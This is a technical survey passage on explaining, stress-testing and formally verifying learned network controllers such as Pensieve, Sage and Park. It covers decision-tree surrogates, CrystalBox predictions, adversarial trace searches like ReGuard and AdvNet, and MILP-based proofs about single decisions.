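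Trustee measures the fidelity of a classifier's tree by the F1 score. For a given class, this score combines two rates: how often the model agrees when the tree chooses that class, and how often the tree agrees when the model chooses it. It can reveal errors that the overall agreement rate doesn't show. If the controller in the table above requests 300 kbps only when the buffer is low, and the tree never requests it, the tree's F1 score for 300 kbps is zero despite 98% agreement. An average of the scores over all actions, weighted by frequency, would not show this error. For models with a numerical output, such as Aurora, Trustee uses R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the tree reproduces.

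Two trees can have equal fidelity but very different rules, so a striking rule may be an accident of the sample. Jacobs and colleagues therefore fit several candidate trees, measure how often each pair makes the same decision on the same data, and keep the tree with the highest average agreement. This makes a misleading tree less likely, but it does not help with states missing from the data, where all the candidates may agree without any data to support them.

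Trustee's users look for three kinds of problem in a tree: a shortcut that gives the right answer for the wrong reason, dependence on a coincidental pattern, and poor performance on data unlike the training set. Jacobs and colleagues report using Trustee to find all three in published models. For example, suppose every recorded attack in a training set came from one laboratory's machines. A detector could learn to recognise those machines instead of the attack, and a tree fitted to it would probably have a test of the machines' addresses near the top.

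An analyst can use such a finding to predict behavior in untested conditions. If the detector relies on the laboratory's addresses, it should miss the same attack from other addresses. The analyst can test this on the original model by changing the addresses, much as the DeepMind researchers separated the floor from the reward in their maze. The tree's fidelity then hardly matters, because the analyst has used the tree only to choose the experiment.

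A tree without suspicious rules does not justify a comparable prediction. Jacobs and colleagues state that one such problem is enough to make a model untrustworthy, but that finding none does not show the model can be trusted.

### Predicting what follows an action

A tree tells an operator which bit rate a controller will pick, but not whether the picture will stall afterwards. Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska (2023), in *CrystalBox*, predict the consequences instead. Their method splits the reward into its components, which for video are quality, quality changes and stalling. For each component c it estimates

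Q_c(s, a) = E[r_c,₀ + γ r_c,₁ + γ² r_c,₂ + …]

where r_c,ₖ is the component's value k steps after the controller takes action a in state s, with the policy making every later choice. Adding the components gives the expected total reward.

To train the predictor, Patel and colleagues run the fixed policy on training traces and record what follows each decision. Some runs begin with an action the policy would not have taken, so that the predictor can also learn what follows from alternatives. They count only what happens in the first few steps after each decision, and consider five steps enough. The predictor would largely miss slower effects, such as a controller settling into a low bit rate for the rest of a session.

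The CrystalBox paper opens with an example of two video states with similar histories. The controller chose medium quality in one and high quality in the other, but LIME listed much the same inputs as important in both. CrystalBox predicted that high quality would cause more stalling in the first state than in the second. An operator can act on this prediction, although it describes what tends to follow an action and not how the neural network chose it. If CrystalBox predicts a better outcome for an action that the controller rejected, either the prediction is wrong or the controller has made a mistake.

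Patel and colleagues tested CrystalBox on Aurora and on a bit-rate controller from Puffer, a public streaming platform. They measured fidelity as the squared error between predicted and observed rewards on traces held out from training. They compared CrystalBox with two methods that estimated future rewards by replaying training traces. One chose traces at random, and the other chose from traces similar to recent conditions. CrystalBox had lower errors than both methods for all three reward components of each controller, whether the predictions were for actions the policy took or for alternative actions.

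A predictor can have a low squared error and still predict rare events poorly. For example, suppose a controller has four seconds of video in the buffer, measures a throughput of 6 Mbps, and requests a 4.3 Mbps chunk of 17.2 megabits. If the throughput holds, the download takes about 2.9 seconds. If it drops to 1 Mbps, the download takes 17.2 seconds, playback stalls for 13.2 seconds, and the QoE penalty is 56.8. If such a drop happens 1% of the time, the correct expected penalty is 0.57. A predictor that outputs this value has a mean squared error of 31.9, because the outcome varies so much. A predictor that ignores stalls and always outputs zero has almost the same error, 32.3.

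The study's alarm tests are therefore more informative. Patel and colleagues checked whether each method could flag decisions that led to a large drop in performance. For the video controller's own actions, CrystalBox caught most long stalls with few false alarms, while both replay methods missed all of them. However, CrystalBox raised many false alarms about high loss for alternative actions in congestion control.

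Even a low rate of false alarms can be a burden when the event is rare. If 1% of decisions lead to a long stall, and a predictor catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the harmless ones, it will raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones in 10,000 decisions.

These tests compare predicted performance with results on new traces, but those traces came from the same sources as the training traces. Most of the Puffer traces had an average throughput well above the highest bit rate, and only a small share had poor conditions. Every method predicted well on fast traces, because the best policy there is to send the highest bit rate. Patel and colleagues also compared the methods on traces where stalls and quality drops could occur, and that comparison is more useful to an operator with a poor network.

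A new kind of network creates a further problem for CrystalBox that a tree does not have. The controller makes the same decision in a given input state on any network, but the consequences depend on the network. In the example above, suppose the new network drops to 1 Mbps after 10% of such states instead of 1%. The expected stalling penalty rises from 0.57 to 5.7, but the predictor receives the same inputs as before and still predicts 0.57. Training it on more traces from the old network would only make its estimate for that network more precise.

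### Deploying the tree in the controller's place

Operators can avoid these doubts about fidelity by deploying the surrogate tree instead of the neural network. The tree then makes the decisions, so it no longer needs to match the network, and anyone can inspect its rules. *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* recommends this, partly because trees use far fewer resources. On a 1200 kbps connection, Pensieve's neural network added 9.36 seconds to a web page's loading time, while the tree added 0.06 seconds.

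The reply is right about single decisions. Software can go through all 200 leaves, list every condition under which the tree picks 4300 kbps with less than four seconds of video in the buffer, and determine whether the tree ever picks 1200 kbps. Reading the tree without software is harder, especially with the 2,000 leaves that Metis used for AuTO.

Fidelity to the original controller can be undesirable in a model meant to replace it. Metis's developers fitted another tree after duplicating examples of the two bit rates Pensieve rarely chose, until each made up about 1% of the data. On the Norwegian mobile traces, this tree's average QoE was about 1% higher than Pensieve's.

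Critics of explaining neural networks after the fact argue that developers should use readable models from the start. Jacobs and colleagues consider this generally impractical for networking because the patterns in the data are too complex. Metis's developers say it is hard to train a decision tree directly that performs as well as one copied from a neural network. If they are right, developers still need a neural network to copy, and the tree can inherit its faults.

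Inspecting the tree also doesn't show how well it will perform. The switching on a steady 3000 kbps link is hard to spot in any one rule, because it arises from how each choice changes the buffer and so the next choice. Test results from the old controller apply to the tree only as far as the two behave alike, so the tree needs its own closed-loop trials.

A tree will also give an answer in states far from its training data. A leaf for throughput below 0.8 Mbps applies equally at 0.7 and at 0.01, even if no training trace went below 0.2. The operator can see which bit rate the tree will request there, but can't tell from the rule whether it is a good choice. Metis's developers call it indisputable that neural networks can handle new conditions because of their huge number of parameters, but write that the same ability in their trees "still needs investigation".

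They did test one tree on a task it hadn't been trained for. AuTO's neural network takes 62 milliseconds per decision, which is too slow for medium-sized transfers, so AuTO schedules those with a simpler rule. The tree is about 27 times faster, and the developers let it schedule medium-sized transfers too, although it had learned only from long ones. Average completion times fell by 1.5% on one set of traffic and 4.4% on another. This is direct evidence that the tree can perform usefully on unfamiliar inputs, but both sets of traffic ran on the same small network of 16 servers and one switch that AuTO's own developers had used.

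## Searching for network conditions that make a controller fail

A surrogate can suggest single input states to test, but a bad session usually comes from a sequence of network conditions, called a trace. Adversarial search looks for traces that make the controller fail. A program generates a trace, runs the controller on it, scores the result, and uses the score to choose the next trace. This needs no access to the controller's internals, so it works on both learned controllers and hand-written algorithms, and it can find failures that no analyst thought to test for.

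The analyst still makes two choices that largely determine the outcome: which traces the program may generate, and what score it tries to raise.

### Random traces and outages

Suppose a controller fails only when bandwidth falls within one particular tenth of its range in each of five consecutive intervals. A random trace of 50 intervals has 46 places where this could happen, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, so only about one trace in 2,200 triggers the failure. A search can do much better if a partial match slightly lowers the controller's performance, because it can keep the intervals that lower performance and vary the rest. If performance drops only when all five intervals match, the search does no better than random sampling.

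Hè and colleagues give a second reason that nearly all random traces are useless, arguing that every controller does well on most of them and every controller fails on most of the rest. The second group also misleads a search that looks only for the lowest reward. On a link of 0.01 Mbps, a four-second chunk at 300 kbps takes 120 seconds to download. A player that starts with four seconds of video and downloads three such chunks stalls for 348 seconds and scores about −1,496. Since 300 kbps is the lowest rate available, no controller could have done better, and the regret is zero. The earlier three-chunk session scored far better, at −10.99, yet had a regret of at least 14.59. A search for low reward would choose the 0.01 Mbps trace over that session's trace, even though the 0.01 Mbps trace reveals nothing about the controller.

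*AdvNet* (Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues, 2026) dismisses traces with no throughput or total packet loss as uninteresting because no controller could perform well on them. A search can avoid such traces by maximizing regret, the gap between the controller's performance and the best achievable, but it must then find the best achievable performance on every trace it tries. A video of 48 chunks at six bit rates has 6⁴⁸ possible sequences of choices. Practical searches therefore compare the controller with a reference, such as another algorithm running on the same trace.

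### Searches from 2019 to 2026

Gilad, Jay and colleagues proposed adversarial search for network protocols in 2019, in *Robustifying Network Protocols with Adversarial Examples*. They used reinforcement learning to train a program that sets the network conditions, and applied it to video streaming and congestion control. Ahmed and colleagues describe this program as a search for conditions in which a protocol performs far worse than a model of the optimum. Most of the 2019 team later worked on AdvNet.

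*CC-Fuzz* (Ray and Seshan, 2022) uses a genetic algorithm instead. It runs a congestion-control algorithm on each trace in a pool of 500, scores the trace by the average throughput in the worst fifth of the run, and fills the next pool mostly with altered versions of the traces that hurt performance most. To keep the search from cutting off the link, *CC-Fuzz* fixes the total number of packets that the link can carry, which gives an average of 12 Mbps. It also limits how unevenly a trace spreads those packets over time, except on very short timescales.

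Within a few generations, CC-Fuzz produced a trace on which BBR, a congestion-control algorithm developed at Google, stalled permanently. The cause was an interaction between unnecessary retransmissions and the way BBR times its bandwidth measurements. Ray and Seshan ran everything in a simulator so that a trace would give the same result every time. But a simulator contains its own version of each algorithm, and one of the bugs they found, in an algorithm called Cubic, existed only in the simulator's version.

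*Genet*, a training system from *Automatic Curriculum Generation for Learning Adaptation in Networking* (2022), applies the search to learned controllers, but uses the results for training. It looks for environments where the current policy performs much worse than a rule-based algorithm and trains the controller further on them, because the policy has the most room to improve there.

AdvNet tests real code on an emulated network. Each trace is a series of intervals lasting 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, with a bandwidth of 1 to 100 Mbps and a latency of 5 to 100 milliseconds in each. When higher performance is better, the score is

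(reference performance − target performance) / the larger of the two

Ahmed and colleagues ran the 17 congestion-control algorithms in Linux against one another, under two weightings of throughput and delay. AdvNet found damaging traces in 448 of the 544 combinations, and every algorithm did badly on at least one trace. One trace kept latency high for about a second and then cut it sharply, so later packets overtook earlier ones. This triggered a rare Linux kernel bug that stopped BBR from sending until a timer expired.

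The results depended heavily on the choice of reference. When Ahmed and colleagues weighted throughput and delay equally, only 6 of the 16 possible references exposed a large weakness in BBR. An analyst who compared BBR with just one of the other ten could have concluded that it had no large weakness.

They also found that the worst trace in a search usually looks less bad on a second run. Measurements on emulated networks are noisy, so picking the highest of many scores favours traces whose scores were too high by chance. If 300 traces all had a true score of 30% and the measurements had a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest measured score would be about 44%. AdvNet therefore uses the last tenth of its time to rerun the 25 most promising traces and drop the weaker ones. Ahmed and colleagues then test the winning trace again.

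All 17 algorithms are hand-written, so these results are not direct evidence about learned controllers, but they do help in judging claims about them. After an hour, the genetic algorithm's scores were on average only 23% higher than those of random generation, so random traces are a stronger baseline than the argument above implies.

### How ReGuard searches

Hè and colleagues built ReGuard to find failures in learned controllers and guard against them with simple rules. Its search produces a complete trace e = (u₀, u₁, …, u_T₋₁), where uₜ describes the conditions at step t. For Pensieve, uₜ is the bandwidth available to the next chunk. For Sage, it is the link's bandwidth and, in some configurations, its packet loss and delay. For Park, it is the time until the next job arrives and the job's size.

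Reinforcement learning trains the program that chooses these values. At each step it observes the state of the system, including the effects of the controller's earlier actions, and sets the next conditions. Its reward is the controller's regret,

R(e) = J(best; e) − J(controller; e)

where J is the expected total reward on trace e. An operator can restrict the search to realistic traces by limiting packet loss, bandwidth or the speed at which capacity changes. Hè and colleagues give a loss limit of 0.01% as an example.

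Hè and colleagues describe CC-Fuzz, AdvNet and the 2019 method as searches for low raw reward. This is wrong about AdvNet, which scores the gap to a reference, and it does not match Ahmed and colleagues' account of the 2019 method. ReGuard is more distinctive in using the best of several references on each trace. It compares Sage with BBR, Cubic and an older algorithm called NewReno. It compares Park with three simple rules, which pick the server that would finish the job soonest, the server with the shortest queue, or the fastest server. Given AdvNet's results with BBR, using several references is an improvement.

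For Pensieve, ReGuard computes the reference from the actual bandwidths for the next K chunks. It tries all 6ᴷ sequences of bit rates and keeps the one with the highest QoE. Suppose a link has carried 6 Mbps for a minute and drops to 0.3 Mbps just after the player requests a chunk. The reference will use 300 kbps for that chunk, while almost any sensible controller will have picked a much higher bit rate. Some of Pensieve's measured regret is therefore unavoidable, because no controller can measure future bandwidth. The references for Sage have no such advantage, since BBR reacts to the same kinds of measurement as Sage does.

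A fair comparison also requires identical conditions. ReGuard gives Sage and each of its competitors a separate emulated link, with its own queue and connection, and applies every change to all the links at the same moment. If the links lose synchronization, it abandons the measurement. Ahmed and colleagues had ruled out reinforcement learning for AdvNet because they could not reliably keep two runs synchronized. For Park, ReGuard copies the simulator's state and runs each rule from that copy on the same arriving jobs.

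The comparison still favors BBR, because the program picks each change of conditions to hurt Sage and BBR runs on the same trace. A search aimed at BBR would probably find traces on which BBR does badly and Sage does well, since AdvNet found weaknesses in all 17 of its targets. A large gap therefore shows that Sage has a serious weakness, but not which algorithm is better overall.

### What ReGuard found

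Hè and colleagues compared ReGuard with random traces, the 2019 method, Genet, and Indago, which predicts failures with a learned model. The table gives the average gap on traces from ReGuard, the strongest competing method, and ordinary test sets.

| Controller | Measure of the gap | ReGuard | Strongest competitor | Ordinary traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | Base-10 logarithm of the QoE gap | 4.84 | 4.00 (random) | 1.09 |
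| Sage | Share of the best reference's score lost | 63.8% | 40.7% (random) | 1.7% |
| Park | Relative gap in completion time | 43.5% | 7.1% (2019 method) | 0.3% |

These figures come from the revised version of the paper, which cites work from July 2026 and is not fully consistent. Park's gap is 43.5% in the main results and detailed appendix, but the experiment with protective rules starts from 33.5%, with no explanation. The abstract gives ReGuard's gaps as 57% to 6 times larger than those of the strongest competitors, while the results section gives a range of 1.6 to 7.0 times. The averages in the table give ratios of about 1.6 for Sage, 6.2 for Park and 7 for Pensieve, the same ratios that Hè and colleagues give in another version on Hè's website.

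Pensieve's logarithm of 4.84 corresponds to an average gap of about 69,000 QoE points, which seems implausibly large for a video session. The most extreme mismatch that Hè and colleagues report probably explains it. On a link carrying 0.001 Mbps, Pensieve requested 4300 kbps where the reference chose 300. At that speed, a four-second chunk takes 17,200 seconds (nearly five hours) to arrive at 4300 kbps and 1,200 seconds (20 minutes) at 300 kbps. With a penalty of 4.3 points per second of stalling, the 16,000-second difference amounts to 68,800 points, so one such decision would be enough to produce the average gap.

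Any viewer would have left long before either chunk arrived. The bandwidth is also 1/200 of the minimum that Mao and colleagues allowed in their traces. The size of Pensieve's gap therefore depends heavily on how slow the search is allowed to make the link, and a floor of 0.2 Mbps would shrink it enormously. Extremely slow links probably also explain why random traces came second, since values drawn from the whole permitted range can include them.

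The pattern of decisions is better evidence of a fault. During periods of scarce bandwidth, Pensieve requested 423 kbps on average, while the reference requested 301 kbps. Pensieve chose 1200 kbps or more in 10.4% of these decisions, compared with 0.04% for the reference. According to Hè and colleagues, Pensieve kept requesting large chunks even after several slow downloads in a row. By then the scarcity was already visible in its inputs, so the reference's knowledge of the future cannot fully explain the difference.

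On one trace with high bandwidth and intermittent packet loss, Sage got 94% less throughput than BBR. BBR kept the link nearly full, while Sage slowed down sharply when packets were lost. Packet loss often means that a queue has overflowed, but a radio link can also lose packets when it has plenty of spare capacity.

The 94% is a loss of throughput alone, whereas the 63.8% in the table is a loss in a combined score: 0.60 × rate + 0.25 × delay score − 0.15 × loss, with each part between 0 and 1. A sender that transmits almost nothing causes no queue, so it can still score 0.25 out of a possible 0.85. Unless it also loses packets, its gap cannot exceed 0.60/0.85, or 70.6%. The largest gap ReGuard found for Sage was 70.2%, close to the limit for a controller that has nearly stopped sending.

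Sage also recovers slowly. On a trace where bandwidth drops from 150 to 5 Mbps and later returns, BBR had more than 1,000 packets in transit within 0.95 seconds of the end of the longest drop, while Sage took 1.85 seconds to exceed 100.

In one stretch of 107 jobs, a few bursts of large jobs interrupted a stream of small ones. Park sent 97.3% of the small jobs to slow servers, and 86.5% to a single slow server, while fast servers were idle. The rule that picks the server with the earliest finishing time sent 81.1% of the same jobs to fast servers.

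Across all the workloads that ReGuard found, the controller sent 76.3% of jobs to that one slow server, although at least one fast server was idle at 98% of the decisions. On ordinary workloads that server received 5.6% of jobs, less than an even share among the ten servers, so a record of ordinary decisions would have shown little sign of the problem. Park's failure is the most convincing of the three, because a simple rule avoids it and a run of small jobs is a plausible workload. An analyst could now check it without a search, by generating more workloads of this kind and counting how many jobs each server receives.

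These results don't measure how often the conditions occur in service. An operator can estimate this from its own records, for instance by counting sessions in which a fast, uncongested link lost packets intermittently. If it finds none, Sage's most dramatic failure may not matter on that network.

### What a measured gap proves

Hè and colleagues prove a theorem about how close their search comes to the worst case. Let R(e) be the true regret on trace e, and M(e) the regret that ReGuard measures against its reference. The search returns a trace f, while the true worst trace is w. Two errors separate them:

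- ε is the search error, or how far M(f) may fall short of the highest measured regret on any permitted trace.
- δ(e) is the reference error, or how far the reference may fall short of the best achievable performance on trace e.

The proof takes four steps:

1. R(f) ≥ M(f), because the reference cannot beat the best achievable performance.
2. M(f) ≥ max M(e) − ε, by the definition of ε.
3. max M(e) − ε ≥ M(w) − ε, because w is one of the permitted traces.
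4. M(w) − ε ≥ R(w) − δ(w) − ε, by the definition of δ.

Together these give R(f) ≥ R(w) − ε − δ(w), so the regret on the trace that ReGuard found is within ε + δ(w) of the worst possible.

The first step alone is useful to an operator. The worst case is at least as bad as any trace the search finds, so R(w) ≥ R(f) ≥ M(f), and the measured gap is a lower bound on the worst case whatever the values of ε and δ. One trace is enough to establish this bound, and anyone can rerun it. If measurements are noisy, the trace needs a second run, because the theorem concerns expected scores and the search may have picked a trace whose measured gap was large by chance.

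An upper bound on the worst case also requires limits on ε and δ(w). Rearranging steps 2 to 4 gives R(w) ≤ M(f) + ε + δ(w). If a search measures a gap of 10 points and the operator knows that ε is at most 5 and δ(w) at most 3, the worst case lies between 10 and 18. Without a limit on ε, the worst case could be anything above 10. Hè and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is conditional and do not claim that reinforcement learning always achieves a small ε. To measure ε, they would have to know the highest regret on any trace, which is what the search is meant to find.

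The value of δ depends on what counts as achievable. For Sage, if achievable means the best of BBR, Cubic and NewReno, δ is essentially zero because ReGuard runs all three, but the theorem then does not account for any better algorithm outside those three. If achievable means the best that any algorithm could do, δ is unknown.

A search that finds no serious weakness is weak evidence that a controller has none, as Pensieve shows. Indago, Genet and the 2019 method all found traces only slightly worse for Pensieve than ordinary ones, with average gaps of 1.21 for Genet and 1.19 for the 2019 method on the logarithmic scale. An operator who had run all three might have concluded that Pensieve had no serious weakness. ReGuard then found a gap about 3,500 times as large as Indago's. Even if most of that gap comes from unrealistically slow links, the three earlier searches missed the behaviour that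 caused it.

If a controller does not fail on any trace in an independent random sample, that result puts an upper bound on its failure rate for traces drawn in the same way, just as a set of recorded traces without failures does. A search that finds no failure gives no such bound, because it does not sample traces from a fixed distribution. An operator can reasonably use both a search to look for rare failures and a random sample to estimate how common failures are.

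### Changing the inputs instead of the network

A search could also alter the controller's inputs directly instead of varying network conditions. Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of search in *CCLab*, testing two learned controllers, Orca and Canopy. Canopy's developers use formal proof during its training to make it steadier.

In the first test, a program trained by reinforcement learning altered one input, the minimum round-trip time, by up to 5% or up to 50%. The minimum round-trip time is the shortest time so far between sending a packet and receiving its acknowledgment, and a sender uses it to estimate how long the trip takes when no queue has formed. Chen and colleagues compared the learned controllers with BBR and Vegas, a conventional algorithm that responds to delay.

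Changing the minimum round-trip time on its own can create states that no network could produce. Suppose the path takes 20 milliseconds and has no queue, so the minimum and the latest round trip are both 20. Raising the minimum by 50% makes it 30, which is 10 milliseconds longer than the latest round trip and so implies a queueing delay of −10 milliseconds. Only a measurement fault could cause this. The problem gets worse with more inputs. Standard attacks on neural networks follow the gradient of the output to find the most damaging change to all the inputs at once, without ensuring that Sage's 69 measurements stay consistent with one another.

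Chen and colleagues recognize this and present the test as a measure of sensitivity to bad measurements, which is useful because real measurements contain errors. Traces produced by a search, like other synthetic traces, avoid such contradictions, but they can still be very unlikely, as Pensieve's 0.001 Mbps link was.

In the second test, the program controlled the link's bandwidth, between 1 and 96 Mbps. To avoid unrealistic jumps, Chen and colleagues limited the average change per step to 48 Mbps. Two independent random values in this range differ by about 32 Mbps on average, so the limit excludes only traces that are considerably rougher than random noise. The conventional algorithms this time were Vegas, Cubic, Illinois (which uses both loss and delay) and LP (which is meant for background traffic).

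In both tests, the program tried to reduce utilization, the share of the available bandwidth that the sender uses, without letting the queueing delay fall below its normal level. Chen and colleagues added the delay condition after a first attempt in which BBR and Vegas used less bandwidth but also had shorter queues, a different trade-off that is not clearly a failure. The table gives utilization before and after. For shaped bandwidth, "before" is the average on random traces with the same limits, and "after" is the worst result on any of six adversarial traces, each made against a different algorithm.

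| Algorithm | Minimum round-trip time altered by up to 50% | Shaped bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Orca (learned) | 81.4% → 73.7% | 95.6% → 83.5% |
| Canopy (learned) | 94.3% → 91.7% | 89.7% → 82.7% |
| BBR | 81.5% → 66.8% | not tested |
| Vegas | 70.9% → 60.3% | 65.2% → 48.4% |
| Cubic | not tested | 94.5% → 75.7% |
| Illinois | not tested | 98.7% → 80.3% |
| LP | not tested | 85.6% → 56.0% |

The learned controllers lost less than the conventional algorithms in both tests, and Chen and colleagues conclude that they are more robust. But with changes of up to 5%, only BBR lost more than one percentage point, so Vegas was as steady as the learned controllers against small errors. The bandwidth result is more relevant to deployment, although it is based on six traces and two learned controllers.

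It also depends on judging the algorithms by utilization. Canopy had the longest queueing delay of the six on every adversarial trace, and Orca came second or practically tied for second. On the trace made against Cubic, the average queueing delay was 79 milliseconds for Canopy and 72 for Orca, compared with 44 for Cubic and 17 for Vegas. The search imposes a minimum delay but no maximum, so an algorithm can appear robust by keeping its queues long. Long queues may be acceptable for large downloads but would be bad for video calls. LP's large loss also calls for caution, because its designers intended it to give way at the first sign of congestion.

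Chen and colleagues attribute the learned controllers' higher utilization to their quicker reactions. Both controllers adjusted the amount of data in transit far more sharply than the conventional algorithms did, and Orca's adjustments closely followed the changes in bandwidth.

Their results also provide rare evidence of the size of the search error ε. The trace generated against Cubic reduced Cubic's utilization to 86.8%, but the trace generated against Vegas reduced it to 75.7%, with the delay still above the required minimum. The search against Cubic therefore missed a trace that was at least 11 points worse.

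### Whether the two studies conflict

Chen and colleagues report that learned controllers hold up better than conventional algorithms, while Hè and colleagues report that learned controllers fall 43% to 64% short of achievable performance. The findings are compatible because the two teams measured different things.

CCLab compares each algorithm with its own performance on random traces, while ReGuard compares a learned controller with the best alternative on the same trace. A controller's performance can drop less from its normal level than its rivals' does, and one of those rivals can still do far better on some traces. This happened in CCLab's results on the trace made against Orca. Orca reached 85.5% utilization with a queueing delay of 62 milliseconds, while Cubic reached 95.4% with 51 milliseconds, Illinois 95.8% with 55, and LP 90.5% with 41. These three conventional algorithms beat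 Orca on both measures, so by ReGuard's standard Orca had an avoidable loss of about 10 percentage points of utilization.

That is still much smaller than Sage's 94% loss of throughput, possibly because Chen and colleagues changed only the bandwidth, while Sage's loss came on a trace with packet loss. Orca also runs a conventional algorithm underneath its learned policy, which may limit how badly it can perform. Neither study tested the other's controllers, so the results don't show how much of the difference comes from the controllers and how much from the traces.

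An operator choosing between Sage and BBR would learn most from running the search twice, once for traces on which Sage falls furthest behind BBR and once for the reverse. If both searches used the same limits and search time, comparing the two gaps would be fairer than the comparison in either study.

Developers can also train a controller on the traces a search finds, but results so far are mixed. Chen and colleagues retrained Orca with adversarial traces making up 20% of the training mix. Its utilization on the adversarial trace rose from 85.5% to 91.7%, and on random traces it fell from 95.6% to 94.7%, although another of their tables gives the second figure as 90.8%. With 80% adversarial traces, utilization on random traces fell to 34%. Hè and colleagues found that retraining Sage could increase its gap on ordinary traces about fifteenfold. Retraining also produces a new policy, so the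 operator has to repeat any earlier tests, including the search.

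## Proving limits on single decisions

A search that finds no failure leaves open whether one exists. For single decisions an analyst can often settle the matter by proof, because a trained policy is a fixed formula. The analyst states a property in two parts. The precondition describes the input states it covers, for example a buffer below four seconds and recent throughput below 1 Mbps. The postcondition describes the acceptable outputs, for example any bit rate except 4300 kbps. A solver then looks for an input state x and an output y that satisfy

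pre(x) and y = policy(x) and not post(y)

Such an x is a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by running the policy on x. If the solver proves that none exists, the property holds for every input state that meets the precondition, including untested ones.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls this step-wise verification, because it examines one decision and ignores what follows, and describes it as the most mature way to verify such policies. The problem is still NP-hard, and in the worst case the solving time grows exponentially with the neural network's size.

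### Turning a neural network into constraints

Most of the policies in this research consist of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(v) = max(0, v). A solver for linear constraints cannot handle the maximum directly. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, describe an encoding that researchers later applied to network controllers. For a layer with weights A and constants b it is

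y − s = Ax + b, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0

Here y is the layer's output and s is the size of any negative part. If a unit's sum is 0.2, the correct solution is y = 0.2 and s = 0, but y = 0.5 and s = 0.3 also fits. The encoding therefore adds a binary variable z for each unit, which forces s to be zero when z is 1 and y to be zero when z is 0. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints on ordinary numbers and binary variables, for which fast general-purpose solvers exist.

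Solvers usually turn the yes-or-no rule into two more linear constraints, y ≤ M⁺z and s ≤ M⁻(1 − z), where M⁺ and M⁻ limit how far the sum can go above and below zero. Tighter limits save a lot of time. On neural networks with 70 hidden units that recognise handwritten digits, Fischetti and Jo's solver finished 7% of its problems within five minutes using limits it calculated itself, and 67% using tighter limits calculated in advance. Some networks with just over 100 hidden units took an hour or more.

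A made-up policy with one input and two units shows what a proof can add to test data:

g(x) = ReLU(x − 0.2) − 3 × ReLU(x − 0.8)

Suppose x is the measured throughput, scaled to between 0 and 1, and g should never fall as x rises. For each setting of the binary variables, g is a straight line.

| Range of x | First unit | Second unit | g(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | off | off | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | on | off | x − 0.2 |
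| 0.8 to 1.0 | on | on | 2.2 − 2x |

The fourth setting, with only the second unit on, is impossible because x would have to be both below 0.2 and above 0.8. If every recorded throughput is below 0.8, g never falls on the data, however many records there are. A solver that looks for two values x < x′ with g(x′) < g(x) can return x = 0.8 and x′ = 1, where g drops from 0.6 to 0.2. Without the binary variables, the solver could set the second unit's output to 0.5 at x = 1 and report g(1) = 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.7, a value that the policy never produces.

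### Proofs about Pensieve

*Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification* (Dethise, Canini and Narodytska, 2021) applies this encoding to the trained policy supplied by Pensieve's developers, which has about 110,000 parameters. The policy's last step, softmax, turns six outputs into probabilities. Softmax is not linear, but it preserves the order of the outputs, so the solver can compare them before that step. The proofs can therefore establish which bit rate is most probable, but not how probable it is.

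The precondition can also exclude impossible inputs, such as a buffer above the player's capacity. The tool can set these limits to the lowest and highest values of each input recorded in a data set. But a proof with such limits doesn't cover throughput below the lowest recorded value, which is one of the conditions an operator would most like to know about.

Most of the tests concern two input states. One comes from an artificial session with constant throughput and an average buffer, and the other from a moment in the test set when the policy gave several bit rates a high probability. For each state, Dethise, Canini and Narodytska looked for the smallest change in the inputs, as a share of each input's range, that could change which bit rate was most probable.

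| Inputs that may change | Steady session | Uncertain decision |
|---|---|---|
| All 25 | 8.1% | 4.2% |
| All throughputs and download times | 20.0% | 6.2% |
| All throughputs | 28.8% | 8.5% |
| Buffer | 33.5% | 14.0% |

Each figure in the table took between 16 seconds and about nine minutes to compute, including repeated calls to the solver. In the steady session, no combination of changes below 8.1% alters the decision, which random testing could have suggested but not proved.

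They also let some inputs take any value, as if the measurements had failed. Arbitrary throughputs could change the decision in both states, but the solver proved in less than eight seconds that arbitrary chunk sizes could not change it in either. The 2019 experiment that hid inputs on a single video had left open whether Pensieve would respond to chunks of unusual sizes, and this result partly answers that question, but only for two states. Chunk sizes may still have some effect. In the steady session, letting them and the number of remaining chunks change together with the buffer lowered the required change from 33.5% to 32.9%.

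On one query, the solver ran for an hour without determining whether arbitrary download times could change the decision in the steady session. When only the four latest download times could vary, it proved in about seven seconds that the decision could not change.

### The bit rate that is never most likely

The best-known of these proofs concerns 1200 kbps, one of the two bit rates that Pensieve almost never picked in the 2019 recordings. Dethise, Canini and Narodytska claim in their introduction that no input makes 1200 kbps the most likely choice, but the result they describe later is narrower.

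They began with conditions that should favour 1200 kbps: a constant measured throughput of 1200 kbps, a previous bit rate of 1200 kbps, and a buffer that was neither very full nor very empty. The solver found no such state in which 1200 kbps was the most probable choice. They then removed as many of these conditions as they could, and the proof still held with the four latest throughputs at 1200 kbps and the other 21 inputs free to take any value.

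The proof therefore covers full and empty buffers and every previous bit rate, but not a state in which the latest throughput is 1250 kbps. In service, measured throughput will rarely be exactly 1200 kbps four times in a row. Since the aim was to find the fewest sufficient conditions, the solver presumably either found a counterexample or ran out of time when the throughput condition was looser.

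The proof also applies to only one trained policy, and it does not cover 2850 kbps, the other neglected rate. In the states it covers, a player that always takes the most probable bit rate will never pick 1200 kbps, but one that draws bit rates at random will still pick it occasionally.

### RL-Cache and the cost of approximation

The same researchers tried their method on RL-Cache, a learned policy that decides whether a content-delivery server should store a requested object. The policy's units use a function called ELU, which equals x for positive x and α(eˣ − 1) otherwise. A linear encoding cannot represent the exponential, so they replaced ELU with a shifted ReLU, whose usual form is max(x, −1).

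With α = 1, the two functions differ by up to 0.37, at x = −1. Dethise, Canini and Narodytska found the difference generally negligible in the trained network but acknowledge that it weakens the guarantee. The solver's proofs apply to a slightly different policy from the trained one. Using more straight segments would bring the two closer, but solving would take longer.

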